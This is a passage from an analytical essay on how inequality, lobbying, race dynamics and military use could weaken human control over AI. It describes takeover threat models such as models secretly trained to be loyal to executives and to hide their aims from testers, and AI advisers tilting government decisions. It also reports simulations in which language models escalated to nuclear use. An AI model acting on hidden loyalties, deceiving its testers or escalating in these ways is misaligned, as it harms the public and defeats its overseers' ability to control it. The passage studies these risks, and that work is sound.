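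EPI's *Class of 2026* argues that AI is unlikely to be driving the weak job market, because unemployment has risen over the past three years for young people both with and without degrees. This comparison is evidence against AI as a cause only if AI mainly threatens graduates. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) finds that within exposed occupations, the fall in employment was concentrated among young workers *without* a degree. The number of graduates in these occupations rose, but so did their unemployment rate, by 0.55 percentage points. If that is the pattern, AI could have contributed to rising unemployment in both groups.

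### The remote-work explanation

The main rival explanation for the decline in junior hiring is remote work, which became common during the pandemic. New employees learn much of their job from the people around them, so training them remotely is harder and more expensive. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming points out that the decline seems to have started about six months before the release of ChatGPT. The New York Fed found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates into jobs that can be done remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in their unemployment. Fairlie and Wu also found some link between unemployment in 2026 and how easily an occupation can be done from home.

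Remote work and AI are difficult to separate as causes because they affect many of the same jobs. A programmer or a customer service agent can work from home, and a language model can do part of either job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find the gap after controlling for remote work. They add that remote work alone would not predict a decline concentrated in jobs where people use AI for automation. The gap widened further between 2025 and 2026, long after the pandemic. Deming's point about timing is strong evidence that something other than AI started the decline, but it doesn't rule out that AI has since made it worse.

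Evidence from other countries is just as mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a national study from Denmark that found no discernible link between AI and overall employment, and a British study that found firms with high exposure to AI had slowed hiring, particularly of junior staff. On one online freelancing platform, writing jobs fell by 2 per cent within four months of ChatGPT's release, and writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2 per cent.

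None of these studies measures inequality directly, and AI can also narrow the differences between workers. In an earlier study of about 5,000 customer support agents, Brynjolfsson and two other economists found that an AI assistant raised the output of novices by roughly a third and did little for the most experienced. Beginners who are hired may catch up with their colleagues faster, while others may never get hired. Pay has not yet changed much in either direction, and in the ADP data the effects appear in the number of jobs, not in base salaries.

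### Gaps between countries

The decline in global income inequality depended on poor countries growing faster than rich ones, and AI might end that faster growth. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) warned of this in December 2025 in "The Next Great Divergence", a report on Asia and the Pacific. The title refers to the great divergence, when industrialisation made Western Europe and North America far richer than the rest of the world. The UNDP argues that countries with reliable electricity, fast internet, computing power and skilled workers will gain from AI first, and the others will fall further behind. It also sees large benefits, and estimates that AI could add about two percentage points to the region's annual growth.

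Regions start from very unequal positions. The World Inequality Lab calculates that average income, adjusted for prices, is about €125 a day in North America and Oceania and €10 in sub-Saharan Africa. The gap in education spending is even wider, at about €9,000 a year per child compared with €220. A country that spends so little on schools will struggle to train people to use AI well, although a cheap AI tutor could help most where teachers are scarce.

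Trammell and Patel describe a more drastic mechanism. For about 75 years the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because they had plenty of workers and could make them more productive with imported machines and methods. If machines no longer need workers, that advantage disappears, and each country's income depends on how much capital it already has. Oil and minerals would help a few countries, such as the Gulf states where American firms are building data centres. But natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries.

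This applies to full automation, which is still a long way off. In the near term, poor countries are less exposed to AI. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that AI would affect about 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies and 26 per cent in low-income countries. Fewer workers in poor countries risk losing their jobs to AI, but fewer can use it to become more productive.

The UNDP's 2025 *Human Development Report* found that the gap between countries with very high and low human development, a measure that combines income, education and life expectancy, had widened for four years in a row after decades of narrowing. The widening began during the pandemic, before ChatGPT was released, so AI can't have started it.

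### How much of the rise AI explains

Most of the other measures have the same timing problem. The share of wealth owned by the richest 0.001 per cent has been growing since 1995, 27 years before ChatGPT appeared, and most of the recorded fall in the labour share also came before ChatGPT. Generative AI cannot have caused changes that preceded it. Older digital technology may have contributed to both trends, as may globalisation, weaker trade unions and lower taxes on the rich.

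The largest fortunes have grown rapidly, but labour's share of income has fallen slowly, by less than two percentage points in 20 years. Global income inequality had been falling.

AI has probably had its largest effect on inequality so far through share prices. The 500 richest people added $2.2 trillion to their fortunes in 2025, Guterres told the General Assembly, and part of that came from technology shares that had risen on hopes for AI. Anyone who sells can keep these gains, but they depend on investors' expectations of future profits. If AI replaces a great deal of labour, shareholders will have become rich some years before labour's share of income falls, but if it doesn't, share prices will drop and much of this new wealth will disappear.

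## How could inequality weaken control over AI?

High inequality supports the warning only if it makes AI systems harder to direct, correct or stop. People could lose their leverage over companies and governments that no longer need their work. A few owners could make the decisions about AI and profit from risks that fall on everyone else. Rich people could also use their money to weaken the rules, and resentment over inequality could leave societies too divided to agree on rules at all.

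### When nobody needs workers

Companies and governments listen to people partly because they depend on them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, ask what would happen if AI ended that dependence. They use the term gradual disempowerment for a slow loss of human influence that requires no sudden takeover and no rebellious machine. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they will.
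2. People keep them on course deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. They also do so without trying, because none of these systems can run without human work and thought.
3. As AI takes over the work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards things that harm people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble spreads from one system to another, as when a company spends its profits on changing the law.
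6. In the end people can't command resources or affect what happens, and may struggle even to stay alive.

In the American economy, wages make up about 60 per cent of national income and household spending about 70 per cent. Most people are therefore useful to companies as both workers and customers. Someone who loses a job to a machine can no longer put pressure on companies by striking or resigning, and has much less power to do so by shopping elsewhere. A company that chose to keep people in charge of its decisions anyway would be slower and more expensive than rivals that didn't.

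Governments need people to pay taxes, serve in the army and carry out orders. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed states to become more responsive to their citizens. A government that got its revenue from AI companies and kept order with machines would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. Its citizens would also lose a safeguard that works even in dictatorships, since soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

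A 2026 dispute at OpenAI is a small example of the leverage workers still have. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that, amid massive pushback from employees, company president Greg Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future, a political group that wants light regulation of AI. If AI agents had been doing those employees' jobs, he could safely have ignored their objections.

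Rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their people, are the closest thing to a historical test. Several Gulf monarchies fit the theory that this weakens democracy, but political scientists disagree about whether oil is the reason. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over many decades and reported in 2011 that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. However, it still needs its citizens to run hospitals and serve in the army, so its experience offers only mild reassurance about an economy that needs hardly anyone's work.

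*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technical progress. People would take years to lose their influence, and during that time they could still vote, strike and block construction. Mass unemployment might provoke them into stopping the process well before step six. Kulveit and colleagues reply to a similar point that companies would meanwhile be using their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Labour's share of income has so far fallen only slightly, so nobody can yet say whether public resistance or corporate influence would grow faster.

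In this argument, the main cause is automation, and inequality is partly a result of it. If every citizen owned an equal share of the AI companies, people would be rich, but the state would still not need their work. Redistribution might even make matters worse in one respect. Kulveit and colleagues argue that once most people live on government payments, the government has economic leverage over them instead of the other way round. Unequal ownership matters mainly because it determines who gains the power that workers lose.

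### A few people in charge of many machines

Large projects have always required the cooperation of many people, any of whom might object or talk to a journalist. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to run its business. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that AI could let a small group do work on this scale without having to persuade anybody that it was a good idea.

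The profile describes several ways such a group might take over a government. An official could have military AI systems trained to obey him personally instead of the law. A company could secretly make its models loyal to its executives, and those models would pass on that loyalty as they helped to build later ones. A group with much better hackers than everyone else could seize or disable other people's systems. A takeover would not have to look like a coup. In one hypothetical scenario, a company supplies the AI advisers to a powerful government council, and the advisers tilt one decision after another in the company's favour.

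Even if the machines obeyed perfectly, they would obey only a handful of executives or officials, a concentration of control that Guterres objected to in January. Almost everybody else would be little better off than if nobody controlled the machines.

Concentrated power could also make a true loss of control more likely. A small group has fewer people who might notice a mistake and fewer who can insist on correcting it. For example, Hugging Face, an outsider, disclosed the July attack before OpenAI's monitoring noticed it. Training a model to have a secret loyalty would add to the danger, because it would teach the model to hide its aims from the people who test it, which is behaviour that safety researchers are trying to detect.

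These scenarios are still speculative. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, and no company today earns as much as 1 per cent of the world's income. 80,000 Hours also describes forces that work against concentration. Competition could give ordinary customers access to excellent models, and developers who fall behind might catch up.

### Private gain and shared risk

A small group might also make different decisions from the public, even if both knew the same facts. Suppose an AI project will earn its owners $100 billion but adds a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that would cost the world $100 trillion. The expected loss is $1 trillion, ten times the gain.

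If all 8 billion people owned the project equally, each would gain $12.50 and face an expected loss of $125, so they would refuse. Now suppose 1,000 people own it.

| Who owns the project | Gain per owner | Expected loss per owner | Worth it to the owners? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, equally | $12.50 | $125 | No |
| 1,000 people, with the loss spread equally over humanity | $100 million | $125 | Yes |
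| 1,000 people who bear 1 per cent of the loss | $100 million | $10 million | Yes |
| 1,000 people who bear 20 per cent of the loss | $100 million | $200 million | No |

The project is worth it for its owners whenever their share of the gain is more than ten times their share of the loss. As the last row shows, if a disaster destroys wealth in proportion to what people own, extremely rich owners have more to lose and may become more careful. The most dangerous owners are those who would receive most of a project's profits but own little of the rest of the world. Such owners can exist even in an equal society, since a thousand people of average means would face the same temptation. Inequality adds to the danger by letting a few people pay for a huge project without asking anyone else.

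Courts normally discourage people from taking dangerous risks by making them pay for the damage they cause. That wouldn't work for a disaster that did $100 trillion of damage, because no company could pay that much and bankruptcy would limit what its owners lost. Markets don't reward precautions either. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) quotes Jason Matheny's explanation that extinction risks are market failures, because a person who invests in reducing them gets no perceptible benefit. If removing such a danger were worth $1 trillion to the world, it would be worth only $125 to an average person.

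A loss of $100 trillion is roughly one year of the world's output, so the example describes an economic disaster rather than extinction. If the disaster killed everyone, including the owners, some owners would refuse to take a 1 per cent chance of it, but others might accept. American regulators value preventing one death at about $13 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of dying is worth $130,000, far less than a gain of $100 million. But that rate comes from choices about much smaller risks, and rich people would probably demand much more.

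The example also leaves out everyone who benefits from a project without owning it. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations, while most of the rest went to consumers. If that held for AI, a project that earned its owners $100 billion would be worth about $5 trillion to the world. An equal society might well go ahead with it despite the risk.

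We also don't know that the risk is 1 per cent. If the chance of disaster were below 0.1 per cent, the gain would outweigh the expected loss even without any benefit to consumers. Owners who believed the risk was that low would think they were helping the world. But they have a reason to believe it because they profit from the project, so it matters whether anyone without a stake in it can check the estimate and refuse permission.

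### Lobbying

The owners have a further advantage if they can influence the rules that would restrain them, and AI companies try to. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a report for the campaign group Public Citizen, counted the federal lobbyists in the United States whose disclosures mentioned AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles. There were 3,570 in 2025, up from 1,332 in 2022, and they made up 26 per cent of all federal lobbyists in 2025. Companies and their trade groups did 82 per cent of the hiring, and unions, universities and advocacy groups did some of the rest.

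Most of these people also lobby on other subjects, so the count exaggerates the effort that goes into AI. The fees are a better guide, and Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026) puts them at almost $130 million for 2025. A campaign group would struggle to match that sum, which is small for an industry that invests hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Spending has kept rising. According to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), the chip maker Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million on lobbying from July to September 2026, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, a quarterly record for each.

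Tanglis and O'Grady conclude that the lobbyists have "effectively throttled" federal regulation of AI. Their figures don't establish this, because Congress also fails to pass laws on subjects that attract few lobbyists. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that disclosed spending doesn't prove that a company changed any decision, and that listing a bill doesn't show which side the company took. Anthropic has supported several laws that its competitors opposed.

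### Campaign money in the 2026 elections

The American congressional elections of November 2026 offer better evidence because they had winners and losers. Two networks of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on federal elections, opposed each other over AI. The figures below come from NDTV Profit, and the total for Public First is the group's own figure.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
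|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light national rules that override state laws | Stricter safeguards |
| Backers | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg Brockman and others | Anthropic, Dario Amodei and others |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's success rate is inflated because the group mostly chose candidates who were going to win anyway. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated a few days before the election that only 5 per cent of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races. The industry lost the November contest on which it spent most. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that two groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate whose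 opponent called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures.

The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. In Montana, a Republican primary candidate lost by 30 points after one of the industry's super PACs spent $877,000 on advertising for his opponent. In the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), he said that a grassroots candidate could not compete with that kind of money, but such a large margin probably had other causes too.

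Even a winning candidate may not do what a donor wants. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then endorsed state AI rules that its funders oppose.

Election results can't show how many politicians kept quiet about AI because they feared the same treatment as Bores. Political spending is also more effective at blocking laws than at passing them. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the American Senate, so 41 senators can block one, as Leading the Future's spokesman reminded advocates of regulation after the election. The industry can therefore lose most of the close races and still get what it wants, which is no federal rules.

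Rich donors do not always push for weaker AI rules. Public First, which supports stronger ones, also got much of its money from the AI industry, and it outspent its rival, Leading the Future. But this left voters relying on one group of rich donors to restrain another. In Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, a campaign finance expert described Leading the Future as "a really small group of people". Elon Musk alone, who owns an AI company among other businesses, spent more than $445 million on the elections, nearly four times as much as the two networks together.

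### Do rich people get the laws they want?

The best-known attempt to answer this question is a 2014 study by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They compared opinion polls with what happened to 1,779 proposed changes in American federal policy between 1981 and 2002. The government adopted about 45 per cent of the changes that four in five affluent people supported, and about 18 per cent of those that only one in five supported. Once Gilens and Page accounted for the views of affluent people and interest groups, the opinions of average citizens made almost no difference.

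Critics replied that the two groups mostly want the same things. Majorities of affluent and middle-income people agreed on about nine out of ten proposals in the data. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53 per cent of the time and the middle 47 per cent, a gap too small to suggest an oligarchy. Gilens and Page answered that agreeing with influential people is not the same as having influence. They are right, but when two groups agree so often, it is very hard to tell statistically which of them the government listened to.

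The study bears only indirectly on AI. Its "affluent" people were at about the 90th percentile of income, which is the level of a well-paid professional, not a billionaire investor. It also found that governments leave most things as they are, even when large majorities want change. That alone could explain why Congress has passed little of the AI regulation the public wants. There is good evidence that wealthy people influence policy, but nobody has measured how much this has weakened AI rules.

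### Distrust and division

AI rules also depend on whether people who disagree about most things accept the same regulator. They may refuse if inequality makes them distrust officials, experts and one another. People in more unequal countries tend to trust each other less. In the United States, the political scientists Nolan McCarty, Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal showed that income inequality and the political distance between the parties in Congress rose together from the 1970s, after both had been lower in the middle of the twentieth century.

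These are correlations, and something else could be the cause. The parties also moved apart because conservative Southerners left the Democrats. Polarization may also increase inequality, since a deadlocked Congress finds it harder to pass laws that reduce it. The sociologists Malcolm Fairbrother and Isaac Martin tested the link between inequality and trust more strictly in 2013 by following American states over time. People were less trusting in more unequal states, but trust had not fallen further in the states where inequality had risen most. Their result seriously weakens the claim that rising inequality destroys trust.

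AI has not yet become a partisan issue. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) cites a survey in which almost identical shares of Republicans and Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. In another survey, 80 per cent of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant AI developed more slowly. *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) reports the same worries among religious conservatives and left-wing critics of billionaires.

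Resentment of the rich may have helped the case for regulation, since many successful candidates in 2026 ran against technology billionaires. But resentment is a clumsy way to control AI. A town that refuses a data centre avoids higher electricity bills without finding out whether a model can be trusted, and the company can build somewhere else.

### Basu's wealth tax

In September 2026 Kaushik Basu, an economist at Cornell University and former chief economic adviser to the Indian government, argued in Mint that the danger of AI makes it more urgent to reduce extreme inequality. He thinks proposals to pause AI may fail because of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would be better off cooperating. He also thinks a few very rich people using AI to set up a worldwide dictatorship is a more realistic prospect than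 AI agents turning against their makers. Owners who command swarms of agents could become more powerful than most governments.

His remedy is a special tax on the wealth of the super-rich, with the proceeds going to people below a certain income. He doesn't specify the tax rate or the income threshold. The economist Gabriel Zucman has proposed a minimum yearly tax of 2 per cent for billionaires. At that rate, the largest fortunes would still double in about 12 years, instead of nine. They would shrink only if the tax rate exceeded their growth rate.

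A wealth tax would also do little to discourage a risky project directly. In the example above, the owners who bear 1 per cent of the loss would still go ahead for a gain of $100 million each unless taxes took more than nine-tenths of it. The tax would work better against political influence, because it would leave donors with less to spend and might force some to sell shares in the companies they control. But the two AI networks spent a combined $117 million, which is so small beside the fortunes behind them that even a heavy tax would leave plenty for campaigns. Limits on donations would reduce political influence more directly, but Basu also wants to give money to the poor, which such limits would not do.

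### Would a more equal world keep control?

One objection is that the owners may lose control too, because owning an economy doesn't guarantee the ability to direct it. Britain's landed aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the country's wealth and control of Parliament, yet over the following century and a half they lost their dominance to people who built factories, railways and banks. Human owners of an AI economy might lose theirs in a similar way if AI systems could acquire property of their own. Suppose 1 per cent of the remaining human share of wealth passed to such systems in every round of investment. After 69 rounds, people would own about half the share they started with, however equally they had divided it among themselves.

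This objection is correct about the technical problem, since sharing the profits equally would not make a model obey instructions or stop it from hiding its mistakes. But premise 4 is only that inequality makes control weaker, and owners decide to build a dangerous system before it can escape from them. The objection also gives owners a selfish reason for caution, if they believe it. Yet several heads of AI companies say publicly that the danger is serious and continue to build, perhaps because each expects a rival to do so otherwise.

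Another objection is that a few developers are easier to supervise than many. A regulator can station inspectors in five companies but not in five thousand, and in Shovelain and Turchin's model the risk rises with the number of groups that have a dangerous technology. By contrast, Basu notes that the only country to use atomic bombs in war did so while it had a monopoly. But a single case from the end of a world war is weak support for spreading dangerous technology more widely.

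The objection is right about the number of developers, but it doesn't follow that those developers should be rich enough to choose their own supervisors. A country can have a few nuclear power companies and a strong independent inspectorate, and the small number is useful because of the inspectorate. In September six technology companies agreed with the White House to regulate themselves, with internal controls and outside auditors, under a pact that President Trump called "morally binding". Six companies would be few enough for the government to inspect properly if it had the power and the will.

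Very unequal societies have regulated dangerous technologies before. In 1863 most British men and all British women had no vote, and a small minority owned nearly all the wealth. Parliament nevertheless passed the Alkali Act, which required factories that made soda to capture at least 95 per cent of the hydrochloric acid gas they produced and provided for inspectors to check. The gas had been killing trees and crops for miles. Lord Derby, a former prime minister who owned an estate near the worst factories, led the parliamentary inquiry that preceded the law.

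The Act is good evidence that regulation is possible despite inequality. It also fits the arithmetic of private gain and shared risk, since the landowners bore much of the damage and received little of the profit. Rich people would also suffer from a general loss of control over AI, which gives them a reason to want rules. But Lord Derby could see the dead trees while there was still time to save the rest, whereas the harm from losing control over AI might not be visible until it is too late to prevent.

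## How could rivalry and war weaken control over AI?

Premise 5 of the warning is that war and the rivalry that leads to it weaken control over machines. This can happen even when every rival would prefer to be careful. A company that expects a competitor to overtake it may cut short its safety tests, and an army that expects the enemy to fire first may let a machine choose the targets. Researchers call the pressure on rivals to cut safety work for fear of being overtaken "race dynamics".

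### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this pressure mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster for everyone.

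Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity, which is a number between 0 and 1. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the stronger one leads by 0.1, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the weaker team could win by going just below 0.4, and would gain almost 0.4 by doing so. Letting the leader win would be worth 0.25 to the weaker team, because the leader would have a 50 per cent chance of a success that the weaker team values at 0.5. The weaker team would therefore cut its precautions, and the leader would have to cut its own to stay ahead. They stop when the leader's safety level has fallen to 0.2, because the weaker team would then get about 0.1 whether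 it overtook the leader or not. The leader wins, but has an 80 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

A team with a large lead can take precautions and stay ahead, because its rivals can't catch up by dropping theirs. Inequality between developers therefore lowers the risk. This is compatible with premise 4, which concerns the gap between the owners of AI and everyone else, because this model leaves that gap out.

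The second and third rows show how war could raise the risk. The lead is the same in both, but the chance of disaster triples when enmity rises from 0.5 to 1. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

They also found that ignorance can be safer than knowledge. Their formulas give these average risks when capabilities range from 0 to 1:

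| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% | 60% |
| Only its own | 56% | 67% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by cutting precautions, since it probably wouldn't have won anyway, while one that knows a rival is close behind has to cut them to stay ahead. Safety inspectors could avoid adding to this problem by reporting only on a rival's precautions, because in the model the harm comes from knowing how capable the rival is.

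The model shows how a race could lead careful people to act dangerously, but it contains no data about real developers. It assumes that skipping precautions always makes a team faster. The risk falls if differences in skill matter more. With two teams at full enmity that know each other's capabilities, the risk drops from 67 to 23 per cent when the range of capabilities is four times as wide. The model also gives the whole prize to whoever finishes first, whereas several companies now sell AI systems of similar ability. OpenAI paused some of its training after the attack on Hugging Face, so a company with close competitors can slow down for safety, at least briefly.

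### Deciding and approving

In combat, a delay of seconds can be fatal. Since the 1980s, warships have carried guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles, because a sailor couldn't aim in time. These guns have caused little controversy, since they fire at missiles in a small area around the ship and the crew can switch them off.

The pressure becomes more dangerous when both sides automate attacks on people. Suppose an officer needs 30 seconds to approve a shot and the enemy's machine needs two seconds to fire. The officer's side will lose the exchange unless it drops the approval. Both sides might prefer a war in which people approve every shot, but either side would be at a disadvantage if it were the only one to wait. Jamming adds to the pressure. In Ukraine, both armies jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, so a drone that can finish its attack alone is more likely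 to hit its target.

The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains the three terms the American military uses for human control over weapons. With a human *in* the loop, a weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected. With a human *on* the loop, it selects targets itself, but a person watches and can stop it. With a human *out* of the loop, it selects and attacks targets on its own once someone has activated it. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not a human in the loop. A commander can meet the requirement by studying an area and deciding to send in an autonomous weapon.

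Even a human in the loop may have little control. Someone who decides on a target weighs the evidence and could choose another target or none, but someone who only approves a machine's proposal has to find a reason to refuse it. People tend to trust such proposals too much, a habit psychologists call automation bias, and it is harder to resist when there is no time to check.

### Targeting in the war on Iran

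The American campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026 is the best-documented recent case. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System to find targets and choose weapons for them. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data on one map. Since late 2024 it has also included Anthropic's Claude. Commanders can request a list of missile batteries, for example, ranked by importance, and within minutes of a strike the system can use the damage reports to produce a new list.

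According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, ten times as many as would have been possible before Maven. By the White House's count, they had struck more than 13,000 after 38 days. One officer approving all the first day's strikes would have had about 86 seconds for each. Many officers shared the work, and staff had probably chosen many of those targets before the war, so the real time per target is unknown.

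Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said in a statement quoted by DefenseScoop that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He also said that AI turns processes that took hours or days into seconds. Both statements can be true, but that speed makes it harder to know how much control the human decisions provide.

CSIS argues that Maven can speed up targeting without making people's judgment worse. Drew Cukor, who led the project in its early years, said analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and only 3 per cent analysing it. If software gathers the data, analysts could spend longer thinking about each target. But an army can also use the time it saves to attack more targets with fewer staff. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion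 of Iraq.

In a hypothetical targeting system, 5 per cent of proposed targets are mistakes. Reviewers who consider 100 targets a day and catch four of the five mistakes let one through. If the system proposes 1,000 targets a day and hurried reviewers catch only 10 of the 50 mistakes, 40 get through. A tenfold increase in targets therefore leads to a fortyfold increase in wrongful strikes.

It is unclear whether anything like this happened in Iran. On the first day, an American cruise missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed over 170 people, most of them children. According to Klare, a preliminary military assessment found that American intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long been a school. He also writes that AI had put the school on a target list without adequate human supervision. But officials told *The New York Times* that the cause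 was probably human error, not new technology. The two explanations overlap, because an officer who checks a target proposed by AI against the same outdated map will approve it.

### AI and nuclear decisions

Payne (2026) points out in *AI Arms and Influence* that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. But AI could still shape that decision through the warnings and advice that leaders receive, which concerned the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

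A false alarm in 1983 shows how much can depend on the person who receives a warning. On 26 September, Soviet satellites reported five American missiles in flight. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five, and reported a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. The warning Petrov doubted was simple, and the system hadn't taken into account how large a real attack would probably be. An officer might find it harder to disagree with a fluent, detailed assessment from an AI system that already discusses the number of missiles.

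Rivalry also gives states a reason to reduce human control on purpose. A threat to retaliate deters an enemy only if the enemy believes it, and a leader might lose their nerve. Payne cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz which suggest that automated nuclear threats may be more credible for this reason. The Soviet Union took a step in this direction in the 1980s with Perimeter, a system that still relied on people but was designed to pass launch authority to a small crew in a bunker if an attack had killed the leadership.

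### Crises played by language models

In "Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making" (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and five colleagues tested how models behave when they do make the decisions. They had each of five models play all eight countries in an invented world and choose actions that ranged from talks to nuclear attack. The models, which are now long out of date, tended to build up arms and escalate, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

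Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, ran a longer and more demanding test with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, six for each pair of models and one for each model against itself. In every turn, a model had to:

1. assess the situation, its opponent and its own abilities;
2. predict the opponent's next move;
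3. announce what it intended to do, and choose what it would actually do.

Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could react to the other's current move. They chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw these options as descriptions without numbers. Payne also included accidents, in which the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model knew the change was unintended.

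| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Threats seldom worked, since opponents backed down after only a quarter of the moves at nuclear level. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the two cases involving GPT-5.2, the accident rule turned a lesser nuclear move into all-out war.

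The most useful finding is that GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all of them to the other models. In games with a fixed deadline, it escalated sharply when it faced defeat, and it won most of them. A tester who tried only games without a deadline might have concluded that the model was safe to advise a government. But Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story, because no crisis was played both with and without a deadline.

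The 95 per cent figure should also be read with caution. On Payne's scale, *threatening* an all-out nuclear attack ranks above *using* tactical weapons, so a game could pass the threshold without anyone firing a nuclear weapon. The set-up also encouraged aggression. One side had a leader described as willing to take risks, the rising power was told in some scenarios that its opportunity might not come again, and every game ended with a winner. No humans played the same games, so the results don't show whether people would have been more careful. In another study that Payne cites, models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis, but that study used older models.

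Simulations of this kind cannot show how likely a real war is. The models faced no real consequences and may have treated the crisis as a game. A real leader would also get advice from generals, diplomats and allies, and could ignore the model's advice. The games do show that a model's restraint can depend on how someone describes the situation. This matters because nobody can ensure that the description used in a real crisis will match one already tested.

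### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute in 2026 raised the question of who should set the limits on military AI. In July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon later asked the companies to allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but that current models were not reliable enough to power them. The Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any frontier model in such weapons.

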